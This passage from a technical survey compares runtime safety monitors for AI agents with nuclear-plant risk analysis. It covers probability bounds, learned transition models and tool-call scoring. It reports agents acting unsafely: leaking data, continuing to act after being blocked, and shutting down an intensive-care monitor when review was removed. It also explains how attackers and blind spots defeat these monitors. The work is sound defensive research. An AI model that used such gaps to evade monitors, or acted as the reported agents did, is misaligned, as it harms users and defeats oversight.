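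The details of each near-accident are more useful for testing a model than the yearly total. The table shows the events expected over 25 years at a hundred copies of the invented plant, with all equipment in service.

| Event | Expected number in 25 years |
|---|---|
| Loss of outside power | 125 |
| Loss of outside power and failure of exactly one diesel | 7 |
| Loss of outside power and failure of both diesels | 0.24 |
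| Core damage | 0.0024 |

Analysts could check the first figure closely and the second roughly. If both diesels failed together three times, analysts would have good reason to suspect that the model underestimated common causes. They would also discover the missing override from the seven events in which only one diesel failed, because operators would have to use it each time. Studies of near-accidents can therefore reveal an error in the logic long before it contributes to an accident.

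They are much less help with the configurations for which a risk monitor gives its highest figures, because plants spend so little time in them. If each of the hundred plants had one diesel and the pump out of service together for one day a year, they would spend a total of less than seven reactor-years in that configuration over the 25 years. The model predicts only 0.34 losses of outside power in that time, so there would probably not be even one near-accident to compare with the monitor's result.

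## Google DeepMind's probability bounds for tool calls

A reference monitor for an AI agent usually works with yes-or-no facts, such as whether a file contains confidential data. Often nobody knows the answer, so the monitor relies on a classifier, a program that estimates it. In June 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities published a way to use these estimates without first rounding them to yes or no (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*). Their method calculates an upper limit on the probability that a tool call would break a security policy, and blocks the call if that limit is too high. The calculation resembles solving a fault tree, but it does not assume that failures are independent.

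### Rules that need certain facts

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a reference monitor with yes-or-no rules. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results, and which of them could have influenced which. The owner writes the rules in Datalog, a language for logical rules. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email may depend on both untrusted text and sensitive data. Rules can also refer to a user's role or to whether someone has approved the action.

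In a customer-service test, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads, FORGE cut the attack success rate from 14.1 percent to 0.9 percent. But it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 83.7 percent to 62.5 percent.

FORGE's guarantee that the agent obeys the rules holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts the monitor receives are correct. The second condition is hard to meet when the facts come from a classifier that makes mistakes.

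### Checking a call before it runs

When the agent requests a tool call, the DeepMind monitor holds the call and works out what the system's state would be afterwards, such as which files would contain sensitive data. It then calculates an upper bound on the probability that this state breaks the policy. If the bound is within the owner's limit, the monitor runs the call and keeps the new state. Otherwise it blocks the call, discards the projected state and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try another way. Similarly, a maintenance planner enters a job in a nuclear plant's risk monitor to check the risk before the crew starts work.

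Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a two-message example to show why rounding the probability of each fact is dangerous. A policy forbids an agent from sending an outside service anything that depends on a message containing a company's confidential information. The user's first message gives unreleased revenue figures under a project codename, and the second asks for a press release based on them. A classifier gives the first message a 0.45 probability of referring to the company and the second 0.25. A monitor that rounds each probability at 0.5 concludes that neither message refers to the company and allows the call.

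The policy depends on whether *either* message refers to the company. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59, if the two references are independent. It could be as high as 0.70, if the messages never both refer to the company, or as low as 0.45, if the second refers to it only when the first does. A monitor that compares the highest value with a limit of 0.5 blocks the call.

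Rounding at 0.2 instead would also block it. But that monitor would then block a call that depended only on the second message, whose risk is half the limit.

### The file example

In a longer example, an employee asks an agent to remove the sensitive data from file A, combine it with file B and email the result to a supplier. A classifier gives A a 0.9 probability of being sensitive and B 0.2. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1.

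The monitor has a rule for how each command moves sensitive data. A copied file is sensitive if the original was, and a combined file is sensitive if either source was. A redacted file is sensitive if the original was and redaction failed. The email therefore leaks data if A is sensitive and redaction fails, or if B is sensitive. In fault tree terms, these are two minimal cut sets, the first with two events and the second with one.

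If all three facts are independent, the probability that redaction leaves sensitive data from A is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Adding B and subtracting the overlap gives the probability of a leak:

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

But the facts may be related. The tool might fail only on files like A, for example. Without knowing the relationship, the monitor can still limit the result. For two events with probabilities p and q:

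- the probability of p AND q is at most the smaller of the two, and at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative)
- the probability of p OR q is at most p + q (or 1, if that is smaller), and at least the larger of the two

These are called Fréchet bounds. In the example, the AND is at most 0.1 and the OR is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30. This worst case could happen if, out of 100 such tasks, the tool failed in 10, all with a sensitive file A, and B was sensitive in 20 others, for 30 leaks in total. An organisation that blocks at 0.30 or above would stop the email, but it would send it if it assumed independence.

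The difference between 0.272 and 0.30 is small because most of the risk comes from file B, which nobody redacted. The choice of assumption matters more when the agent or its owner changes something, as these calculations with the same numbers show.

| Situation | Leak probability if independent | Upper limit if the dependence is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Redact A only | 0.272 | 0.30 |
| Redact A only, after a person confirms that B is not sensitive | 0.09 | 0.10 |
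| Redact A twice | 0.207 | 0.30 |
| Redact A once and B once | 0.108 | 0.20 |
| Redact neither file | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Confirming that B is not sensitive has the same effect as setting a basic event to FALSE in a plant's risk monitor.

### Running the same redactor twice

If the two passes fail independently, a second pass over file A lowers the chance that redaction fails from 0.1 to 0.01. But if the tool doesn't recognise a certain kind of account number, it will miss that number on both passes. The chance of failure then stays at 0.1, which matches the upper limit.

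This is a common cause failure, like contaminated fuel that stops both diesels. Nuclear engineers handle it differently. In the invented plant with two diesels and a pump, each diesel fails with total probability 0.031, and both fail with probability 0.0019. Assuming independence would give 0.00096 for both, about half the right figure. The Fréchet upper bound would give 0.031, about sixteen times the right figure, because it assumes the second diesel always fails when the first does.

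*Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of choice in nuclear software after one of several similar components fails. The analyst can leave the other components' failure probabilities unchanged, treat every component that might share the cause as failed, or calculate a conditional probability from past failures. Treating them all as failed is closest to the Fréchet bound, and Bäckström and colleagues call it conservative. For a risk monitor, they recommend the conditional probability unless staff can rule out a shared cause.

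Estimating the conditional probability requires records of shared failures. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, in pairs of motor-driven pumps, 1.07 percent of the events in which a pump fails to start disable both pumps. By Bäckström and colleagues' formula, when one pump has failed, there is about a 2 percent chance that the other has failed from the same cause. Such data are becoming scarce. American plants recorded about 33 shared failures a year from 1997 to 2001, but about three a year from 2017 to 2020.

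Software engineers could collect the equivalent data much faster by giving two redaction tools the same thousand files and counting how often both miss something. But the published DeepMind method accepts only the direction of a dependence (positive, negative or none), not its strength. Knowing that two failures are positively related does not lower the upper bound on the probability of both happening, because they could still always happen together.

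Using two different products doesn't guarantee independence either. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested spaCy and Microsoft's Presidio, two common tools for finding personal details in text. On messy text, each found 95.1 percent of names and 45.7 percent of locations. The scores match because Presidio uses spaCy by default to find names and locations. Running both would probably catch no more locations than running one.

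Zafar and Nowaczyk also tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, which found 47.1 percent of the locations and made different kinds of mistakes from spaCy. Used together, the two could miss between 7 and 53 percent of locations, depending on how much their misses overlap. If their misses were independent, they would miss 29 percent.

Shared failures increase risk when one safeguard backs up another, but reduce it when the task needs every safeguard to work. Suppose the agent redacts both files and either failure alone would cause a leak. If the tool always fails on both files or on neither, the upper limit on the probability of a leak is 0.10 instead of 0.20.

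### Why the exact calculation is too slow

A person can work out the Fréchet bounds by hand for a short chain of commands. In a longer run, the same file can affect the result by several routes, and applying the bounds one step at a time may give a higher limit than necessary.

The exact method assigns a probability to every combination of true and false facts. It chooses these probabilities to make a leak as likely as the known probabilities and the rules allow. The file example has six facts, including the intermediate files, so it has 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Each further fact doubles the number, and 30 facts give more than a billion.

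Solko-Breslin and colleagues' faster method keeps only the probability of each fact and the probability that each pair of facts is true together. For 30 facts, that is fewer than 500 numbers. The method then uses a type of optimisation called a semidefinite program to search for the values that make a leak most likely, subject to constraints that every real set of probabilities must satisfy.

The search includes every real possibility and some impossible ones, so its maximum can be higher than the exact answer but never lower. For example, suppose three facts are each true half the time, and each pair is true together one-eighth of the time. The constraints on single facts and pairs allow these numbers, which are impossible because at least one fact would have to be true in 112.5 percent of cases (three times 50 percent, minus three overlaps of 12.5 percent). The monitor may therefore block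 an action that the exact method would allow, but it never allows one that the exact method would block.

### How often a tool fails

The result's accuracy depends on the probabilities that go into it. To estimate a redaction tool's failure rate, an engineer runs it on N files with known contents and counts k failures. The observed rate, k/N, could be lower than the true rate by chance, so the monitor uses a higher figure, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit. At 95 percent confidence, this is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur in only 5 percent of such tests.

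If the tool never fails in N trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3 percent after 100 trials and 1 percent after 300. Ten failures in 100 trials give an observed rate of 0.10 but an upper limit of 0.164. Using the upper limit instead of the observed rate in the file example raises the limit on the probability of a leak from 0.30 to 0.364. Even with 100 failures in 1,000 trials, the limit on a leak would be about 0.32.

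A failure in the test has to mean the same thing as a failure in the policy. Tests of detection tools often count each missed name separately, but a file is unsafe if even one name remains. If a tool misses 4.9 percent of names, as spaCy did on messy text, a file with 20 names has a 63 percent chance of keeping at least one, assuming the misses are independent. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 4.9 to 98 percent. An engineer who entered 0.049 as the failure rate for whole files could underestimate the risk by as much as a factor of twenty.

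The test files must also resemble the real ones. Zafar and Nowaczyk found that spaCy's detection of locations fell from 72.5 percent on clean text to 45.7 percent on text with typing errors, missing punctuation and informal language. They generated the examples from templates with invented town names, which probably made locations unusually hard to recognise. Qwen2.5-3B's detection of card numbers fell from 100 to 54.3 percent, but it mislabelled many of them as social security numbers, which a redactor that removes both kinds would still have removed.

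An average can also hide poor performance on the data that matters most. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 documents in 25 languages. Presidio found 23 percent of the least sensitive items but only 7 percent of the most sensitive, which include medical information and religion. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose language model, found 77 percent of the most sensitive items. A monitor would therefore need separate failure rates for different kinds of data, each estimated from enough trials.

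### What the experiments measured

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands from Intercode-NL2Bash and 377 recorded agent runs from ATBench. The Intercode sequences did not send data anywhere, so they added a final step that shared the output. They generated the classifier's probabilities and the redactor's failure rates at random.

They compared their method with three others. Praline, which Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues (2025) describe in *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs*, also calculates bounds when dependence is only partly known. It starts with rough bounds and tightens them, but in this comparison they used the bounds it had reached after 15 seconds. A Monte Carlo method simulated each run 10,000 times, treating the facts as independent. A deterministic monitor rounded each probability to yes or no, and they reported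 its results for the best of nine rounding thresholds.

The table gives the results when the owner's limit on the probability of a violation is 0.5. An action counts as unsafe if the exact worst-case probability is above the limit.

| Method | Intercode: unsafe actions blocked | Intercode: blocks that were justified | ATBench: unsafe actions blocked | ATBench: blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
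| DeepMind method | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Praline | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Monte Carlo | 70.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Deterministic | 70.2% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

The researchers compared each method with the exact calculation, not with actual leaks, so the 100 percent scores for blocking unsafe actions do not show that the monitor would stop every real leak. A mathematically sound upper bound will always catch whatever the exact calculation catches. The more informative result is that the faster method rarely blocked anything the exact calculation would have allowed. In its lowest result in this comparison, on ATBench with a limit of 0.8, the exact calculation would also have blocked 98.3 percent of the actions it blocked. The researchers do not report what share of all safe actions it blocked.

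The comparison also exaggerates the harm from assuming independence, because much of the Monte Carlo method's shortfall in the first experiment came from using probabilities that were too low. In that experiment, the method drew each probability at random between the classifier's lower and upper bounds. In a second experiment on Intercode, it always used the upper bound, and the share of unsafe actions it blocked rose from 60.0 to 95.8 percent with a limit of 0.2, and from 70.2 to 83.0 percent with a limit of 0.5.

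The second experiment also showed that a method that assumes independence can block too many tool calls. When the researchers specified that all input files tended to be sensitive together, only 60.6 percent of the Monte Carlo method's blocks were justified at a limit of 0.2, compared with 98.2 percent for the DeepMind method. When two files each have a 0.2 chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is 0.36 if they are independent, but only 0.2 if they are always sensitive together.

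The DeepMind method took an average of 0.22 seconds on Intercode and 0.30 seconds on ATBench, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 seconds for Praline. At 0.30 seconds per call, an agent making 200 tool calls would wait about a minute. However, the researchers left out runs with more than 12 input facts and rules because the exact calculation could not handle them, and longer runs would take more time.

Six tasks from Praline's own tests gave some evidence about larger problems. In these tasks, secret values in encryption software may end up sharing a processor register, which could let an attacker learn about them from the chip's power use. Both Praline and the DeepMind method made every decision correctly, but the DeepMind method took an average of 1.9 seconds, compared with 0.33 for Praline.

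The limits in these experiments were high. The researchers call 0.2 "high security", but that limit allows an agent to send a file that has nearly a one-in-five chance of containing sensitive data. With a limit of 0.01, the monitor would block the email in the file example because of file B alone. Even if the owner confirmed that B is not sensitive, file A would still leave an upper bound of 0.10, so the owner would also need a much more reliable redaction tool for A.

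### Attackers and failure rates

Solko-Breslin and colleagues allow for an attacker who may be the agent's user or may hide instructions in something the agent reads. The attacker knows the policy, the tools and their failure rates, but cannot bypass the monitor. The researchers also assume that the attacker cannot make the tools fail more often. They suggest justifying this assumption by giving the tools only inputs from trusted sources or by using tools that resist tampering, but they did not test whether either works.

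This is a strong assumption because a failure rate of 0.1 is an average over test files, but an attacker who learns what the redactor misses can use that kind of input every time. If the redactor always failed, the upper limit in the file example would be 1.0, but the monitor would still calculate 0.30. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a limit calibrated on harmless data needs an extra margin against attack. Ray also found that most of the AI judges in one test missed more violations when an attacker could alter the text they saw.

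Trusted files are not enough if an attacker has taken control of the agent, because the agent can rewrite a file before redacting it. Redaction can also fail without an attacker. Vats and colleagues found that Presidio detected 23 percent of personal details written out in full but only 2 percent of partial ones, such as initials or the last digits of a number. The assumption is more plausible when the redactor reads the original file directly, before the agent can change it.

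### What the monitor tracks

The method mainly tracks data, one of the seven parts of an agent's configuration, by following where sensitive information may have gone. It includes tools and safeguards only as far as an engineer has described them in advance, with a rule for each command and a failure rate for the redactor. The calculation would not change if someone replaced the model, gave the agent a key to the live database or pointed it at the live system, or if last night's backup failed.

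Datalog could represent some of these. FORGE already uses roles and approvals, and an engineer could add a rule that treats deleting live data without a working backup as a violation. The engineer would then need a probability that the backup works and a reliable way to tell the monitor which database the agent is using.

The rules are hard to complete. Copying a file is easy to describe, but for some Intercode commands that run other commands, the researchers had to work out by hand how data moves. Real agents also write their own scripts, which nobody can describe in advance. If a rule wrongly treats a script's output as free of sensitive data, the upper limit no longer holds. The plant flood model that had no event for a stuck valve had the same kind of gap.

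The upper bound can also become too high during a long run. If an agent combines 50 files that each have a 0.02 probability of being sensitive, the upper bound reaches 1.0, although the probability would be 0.64 if the files were independent. The monitor would then block every attempt to send the result, however high the owner set the threshold. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest asking the user for approval when a calculation becomes too large, but warn that people who receive too many requests stop reading them carefully. The same problem would arise if the monitor asked for approval whenever the upper bound became too high.

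A limit on the risk of each action also doesn't limit the risk of a whole task. Ten emails that each have a 0.05 chance of leaking could together have a 0.5 chance of at least one leak. Ray proposes dividing the task's risk allowance by the number of steps, so a total of 0.05 over ten steps allows 0.005 for each. Nuclear plants deal with the same problem by adding up ICDP over time.

The method measures the probability of a violation but not its severity, so a leaked telephone number counts as much as a leaked merger plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce safety rules, suggests using probabilities for early warning and fixed rules to block severe violations that are almost certain.

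The experiments used recorded runs, so they could not show what an agent does after the monitor blocks it. Ray ran a live agent on 389 tasks with and without a monitor. One monitor prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 other attacks succeeded only when it was in place. Some of these may be due to random variation between runs, but a blocked agent does try other actions. The DeepMind method judges each action when the agent proposes it and does not estimate what the agent will do next. Models learned from past runs are meant to provide that estimate.

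## Predicting harm from records of past agent runs

Google DeepMind's monitor uses explicit rules to calculate whether the next action would break a policy. Other monitors use records of earlier runs to learn what an agent tends to do next, and from this estimate the chance of harm several steps ahead. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that puts water on to boil and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. Neither action is dangerous by itself, and the robot has not yet broken any rule. The danger depends on whether the robot comes back in time, which past runs can help to predict.

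### From recorded runs to probabilities

An expert first decides which facts matter for safety and writes each one as a yes-or-no question. Suppose the rule is that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The questions are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes have passed. Each combination of answers is a state. Three questions allow up to eight states, and each further question doubles the maximum, so the expert removes combinations that cannot occur. The expert also marks which states are unsafe.

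Developers then run the agent many times before deployment and count how often one state follows another. They use these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. In an example from Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 31 of the 184 recorded steps from "in the kitchen, stove off" led to a state with the stove on, a probability of 16.85 percent.

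A short record misses some transitions that can happen. Counting alone would give them a probability of zero, so the monitor would treat an accident as impossible if the record contained none. ProbGuard therefore adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the expert considers possible. If the record contains n steps from a state with k possible successors, and m of those steps led to a particular successor, its estimated probability is (m + 1)/(n + k). Transitions that the expert has ruled out, such as a crashed car going on to reach its destination, stay at zero.

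While the agent works, the monitor evaluates the yes-or-no questions for the current situation and looks up the matching state. It then calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from there. The monitor intervenes if this probability is below the owner's threshold, so a higher threshold makes it stricter.

### A stove with three states

This invented model has three states. In the first, the stove is on and the agent has been away for less than ten minutes. In the second, the agent has returned and turned the stove off, which ends the run safely. In the third, the ten minutes have passed, which makes the state unsafe. Developers have recorded 37 steps from the first state.

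| Next state | Times recorded | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Still away | 27 | 28/40 = 0.700 |
| Stove off | 10 | 11/40 = 0.275 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 1/40 = 0.025 |

Let s be the chance of staying safe while the agent is away. At the next step the agent either turns the stove off or stays away and faces the same odds again:

s = 0.275 + 0.7s, so s = 0.275/0.3 = 0.917

With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor does not intervene. Without the imaginary observations, s would be exactly 1. With so few records, a single run can change the decision. If one of the ten safe endings had been an accident instead, s would be 0.25/0.3 = 0.833 and the monitor would intervene.

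The model also gives the same probability whether the agent left one minute ago or nine. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues name this as a main threat to their method, because the probabilities can be wrong if the chosen features leave out relevant history. An expert can add states that track time. ProbGuard's developers do this for a rule that a car must set off within ten seconds of a green light when the way is clear, adding a countdown with a separate state for each tenth of a second.

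### Tests in driving and housework

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues first tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written logic and does not use a language model. They learned a model from 30 simulated runs in each of seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard warned before every violation and raised no false alarms on safe drives. The earliest warning came 15.84 seconds before the violation, but three of the seven came less than a second before, including one at 0.01 seconds.

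Stricter settings gave earlier warnings but more false alarms. At a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning time was 38.66 seconds and the false alarm rate was 100 percent. At 0.5, the false alarm rate was 75 percent. The setting without false alarms gives no warning until the calculated chance of a violation exceeds 70 percent, which would be far too late for an agent that can delete a database in one step.

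These results show more about how well the alarm works than about whether the probabilities behind it are accurate. In one left-turn scenario, ProbGuard calculated a collision risk of 47.15 percent for a slow car with a clear way ahead, and 56.78 percent when another vehicle had priority. The researchers do not report whether collisions occurred at about those rates. Adding up risk over time, as nuclear plants do, would require that check.

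The second test used a GPT-4o-mini agent in simulated household tasks, again with 30 runs per task. ProbGuard either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning listed the safety rule, the current state and the transition that made the situation risky, and the agent could then change its plan.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
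| None | None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent and kept 80.4 percent of the baseline task completion. Stopping runs at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60 percent, but it lowered task completion by 49 percentage points, more than the 38-point drop in unsafe runs.

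The monitor added about 100 milliseconds per check in driving. In the household tasks, the calculation took 430 milliseconds, but the developers could run it in advance for every state and store the results. Looking up a stored result took less than 50 milliseconds with up to 32 states.

Neither setting involves software administration. A few yes-or-no facts describe an unattended stove fairly well, but a coding agent can cause harm through any command it writes. An expert would therefore have to anticipate which facts matter, such as whether a connection to the live database is open and whether last night's backup worked.

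### What the sample-size guarantee covers

ProbGuard has a mathematical guarantee that, with enough runs, there is a 95 percent chance that the calculated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true value. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues estimate that this takes 185 to 1,016 runs in driving and 530 to 100,000 in the household tasks. They deliberately used 30 to see whether the monitor was useful with little data, so the guarantee did not apply to the models they tested.

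Even with enough runs, a margin of error of 0.1 is large. If the calculated probability is 0.95, the true probability could be 0.85. At a threshold of 0.9, the owner accepts a 0.1 chance of a violation, which is equal to the margin of error. Reducing the margin to 0.01 could take up to about a hundred times as many runs.

The guarantee covers only the error from having a limited number of runs, not the error from badly chosen features. If no feature records whether a backup exists, collecting more runs will not show that backups matter. The guarantee also assumes that the recorded runs come from the same process that the monitor is now watching.

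### Office and software tasks

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) applied a similar model to tasks closer to a coding agent's work. They ran a Claude Sonnet agent 357 times in a simulated environment, on tasks such as writing to clients, exporting databases, managing server permissions and fixing tests. Each state in the model records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules assign each state one of five risk levels. For example, an agent that has only read sensitive data is at "mild" risk, and it reaches "violated" if it then sends something over the network that it cannot take back.

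This model has no state for a finished task, so the calculated chance of an eventual violation is 100 percent from every state. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore calculate the chance of a violation within the next five steps. In research and communication tasks, that chance was 85 percent once the agent reached mild risk. In system administration and debugging, it was below 5 percent from every state.

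On 72 test runs, their monitor detected 94.7 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms on 11.8 percent of safe runs. Most of this success could come from knowing the type of task. The agent committed a violation in all 100 communication runs and in 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 administration and debugging runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run at the start, without looking at anything the agent did, would do at least as well over the full set of runs as the monitor did on its test runs. It would catch 180 of 186 violations (96.8 percent) and raise false alarms on 20 of 171 safe runs (11.7 percent).

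The definition of a violation also makes communication tasks look riskier than they are. The labels mostly depend on which tool the agent used and which files it had read, not on what it wrote. An email counts as a leak even if the agent removed all sensitive details.

### DreamGuard's learned states

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses no features chosen by experts. A small language model converts the task, the agent's latest observation and its proposed action into lists of numbers. A neural network combines these with a memory of the run so far and predicts the internal state that would follow the action. This state is also a list of numbers, with no labels such as "stove on".

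From the predicted state, DreamGuard calculates one score for immediate danger and another for danger building up over the next few steps. It blocks the action if the first score is too high. If a combination of the two is too high, it holds the action, for example so that a person can review it. Otherwise it allows the action. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

Lin and colleagues trained the network and set its thresholds only on Dhodapkar and Pishori's runs. They then used the same thresholds on three other collections of agent runs. AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench contain attacks on agents, and ASSE-Security also includes data leaks, misuse of credentials and unauthorised access.

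| Test runs | Unsafe runs interrupted | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

On unfamiliar runs, DreamGuard missed about a quarter of the unsafe ones, and its false alarm rate was three to eight times as high as on familiar runs. The SafetyDrift result may also partly reflect the difference between task types, because the network reads the task instruction.

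The middle column counts an interruption at any point in a run, even after the first harmful action. DreamGuard intervened before that action in 96.3 percent of the unsafe SafetyDrift runs, but in only 34.8 percent of those from ASSE-Security. DreamGuard can also prevent harm by blocking the harmful action itself, so the share of harm it would have prevented on ASSE-Security is between 34.8 and 77.2 percent.

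False alarms matter more in ordinary use than in these tests, because most real runs are safe. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 are unsafe. At the ASSE-Security rates, DreamGuard would interrupt about 8 of the unsafe runs and 97 of the safe ones, which is about twelve false alarms for each real problem.

Lin and colleagues also tested DreamGuard on a live agent based on GPT-5.1, using simulated tools and 100 cases from ASSE-Security. With DreamGuard, the agent handled 72.92 percent of the 48 unsafe cases safely, compared with 18.75 percent without a monitor. Its completion rate on the harmless tasks fell from 94.23 to 90.38 percent, a loss of two tasks. The researchers had set the threshold so that about 60 percent of safe SafetyDrift runs would trigger an alarm. Since the agent lost so few harmless tasks, a false alarm rate set on one kind of run is evidently a poor guide to the rate on another.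 They suggest adjusting the thresholds with data from the setting where the agent will be used.

### Learning from failed tasks

Training DreamGuard requires someone to identify the first harmful step in each unsafe run. This is slow, and the right step is not always clear. When Lin and colleagues had two people label runs independently, the two labelers agreed on the exact step in 80 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

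In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid this work with a monitor that learns only from whether each run succeeded or failed at its task. They tested it on web browsing, customer service, command-line work and other tasks. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on about 10 percent of successful runs, the monitor warned of 56 to 93 percent of failures, depending on the benchmark.

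However, an agent can complete a task and still cause harm. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful customer-service runs against five rules, such as not changing an order whose status no longer allows it, and found violations in 21 of them. A monitor trained on task outcomes treats those 21 runs as good examples. It would also count a run as a success if a coding agent fixed a fault by deleting the only copy of a log.

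### A new model, tool or task

When engineers replace a pump in a nuclear plant, they can change its failure probability and leave the rest of the fault tree alone. A learned transition model is harder to update in parts, because its probabilities describe how one agent behaved on one set of tasks, and a new version of the agent's underlying model could change all of them at once. ProbGuard estimates these probabilities from runs collected before deployment and does not update them while the agent works, so it would keep using the old ones without any sign that they were out of date.

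There is little evidence about how much a new model matters. Dhodapkar and Pishori repeated some of their tasks with Claude Haiku. On those tasks, the chance of moving from mild risk to a violation in one step was 11.6 percent for Haiku and 11.9 percent for Sonnet. But they had only 19 Haiku runs, and both models come from the same company. Huang and colleagues trained on runs from 39 models and say that performance on unseen agents and tasks "remains unmeasured".

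A new tool can shift the probabilities of existing transitions and also make new transitions possible. Suppose an expert rules out any transition to "connected to the live database" because the agent has no key. If someone later leaves a key in a project file, the agent can make the connection, but ProbGuard still gives it a probability of zero. The imaginary observations do not help, because they apply only to transitions on the expert's list. Someone has to revise the list whenever the agent's tools, permissions or credentials change.

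A change of task can matter as much as any of these. A monitor trained on debugging runs would estimate less than a 5 percent chance of a violation within five steps, and that estimate would be badly wrong if the owner then asked the agent to write to clients.

Relearning the model takes time. Dhodapkar and Pishori found that their predictions of the next risk level stopped improving much after about 200 runs. A company that runs an agent thousands of times a day can manage that many, but 200 runs are enough only for common events. Their administration and debugging runs contained just six violations, too few to estimate how one develops. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 runs, 200 new runs would most likely contain no example.

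The monitor's own warnings also change the agent's behaviour. An agent that has just read a warning about the stove may behave differently from one that reached the same state without it, but the recorded runs include only agents that received no warning. The calculated probability therefore describes what would happen if the monitor did nothing. That is the right figure for deciding whether to intervene, but not for choosing between issuing a warning and stopping the run.

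### Finding the source of a rising risk

If the risk rises for no known reason, the owner has to find out what changed. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that estimates whether the source is the system's data, its hardware or its model. The monitor observes only the system's inputs and outputs. It keeps a probability distribution over a hidden risk level for each component and updates all three distributions after every exchange. To learn which behaviour points to which component, it needs past cases with evidence about the cause, such as an experiment in which strange answers stopped after engineers disconnected a data source.

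Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. A clinician asks about giving two medicines together, and the assistant replies that no special review or monitoring is needed. It usually answers more cautiously, and CENTRY had assigned a probability of only 0.04 to a confident answer without sources. The monitor measures surprise as the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 3.2, and flags anything above 2.5.

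CENTRY then rates the data at 0.977, the hardware at 0.011 and the model at 0.036. Each rating is the probability that the component's hidden risk level is above zero, not the probability that a patient comes to harm. The data rating exceeds its limit of 0.3, so CENTRY disconnects a source of doubtful origin and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer.

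CENTRY has not yet been tested in simulation or deployment, and Banerjee and Raju acknowledge the lack of experiments. They chose the numbers in their example to show how the calculation works. They prove several mathematical guarantees, but under strong assumptions. The guarantee about how quickly CENTRY detects a lasting rise in risk assumes that the component's new behaviour is known from the moment it changes, whereas a real monitor would have to discover it.

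Data, hardware and model are only part of an agent's configuration. Banerjee and Raju say that others could add components such as external tools and human oversight, but each would need its own history of cases with known causes. When an owner deliberately upgrades a model or grants a new permission, checking a dated log of changes is a much easier way to find the likely cause. CENTRY's approach would be more useful for changes that the log misses, such as a supplier altering a model without notice or a data source slowly filling with errors.

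## Scoring each tool call by its context

A scoring system rates each tool call using features and weights that its designers chose in advance, so it can start without the records of earlier runs that ProbGuard and similar monitors need to estimate risk. It calculates the score before the call runs, then allows the call, holds it for review or blocks it.

Those features have to include the context of the call. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) took 157 recorded agent tasks and changed one part of the context at a time. In one task, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running a video editor in the original version and an intensive-care monitor in the altered one. The researchers gave such tasks to 20 AI models. When they removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, the models acted unsafely in 52.3 percent of the cases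 they had originally handled safely. Agents often fail to adapt when a safeguard is missing, so a monitor needs to detect its absence.

### A score for the tool and a score for its use

*STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores calls to skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that a user can install in an agent. Each call gets two scores. The fixed score, which is the same every time the agent uses the skill, rates what the skill could do, based on its permissions, the wording of its description and the trustworthiness of its source. Permission to run code or use a database has a weight of 1.00, reading files 0.65 and sending email 0.24. The fixed score cannot exceed 0.40.

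The context score covers this particular use. It combines five signals, each between 0 and 1:

- intent (I): how risky or destructive the user's request sounds
- arguments (A): whether the call contains sensitive data or sends something out
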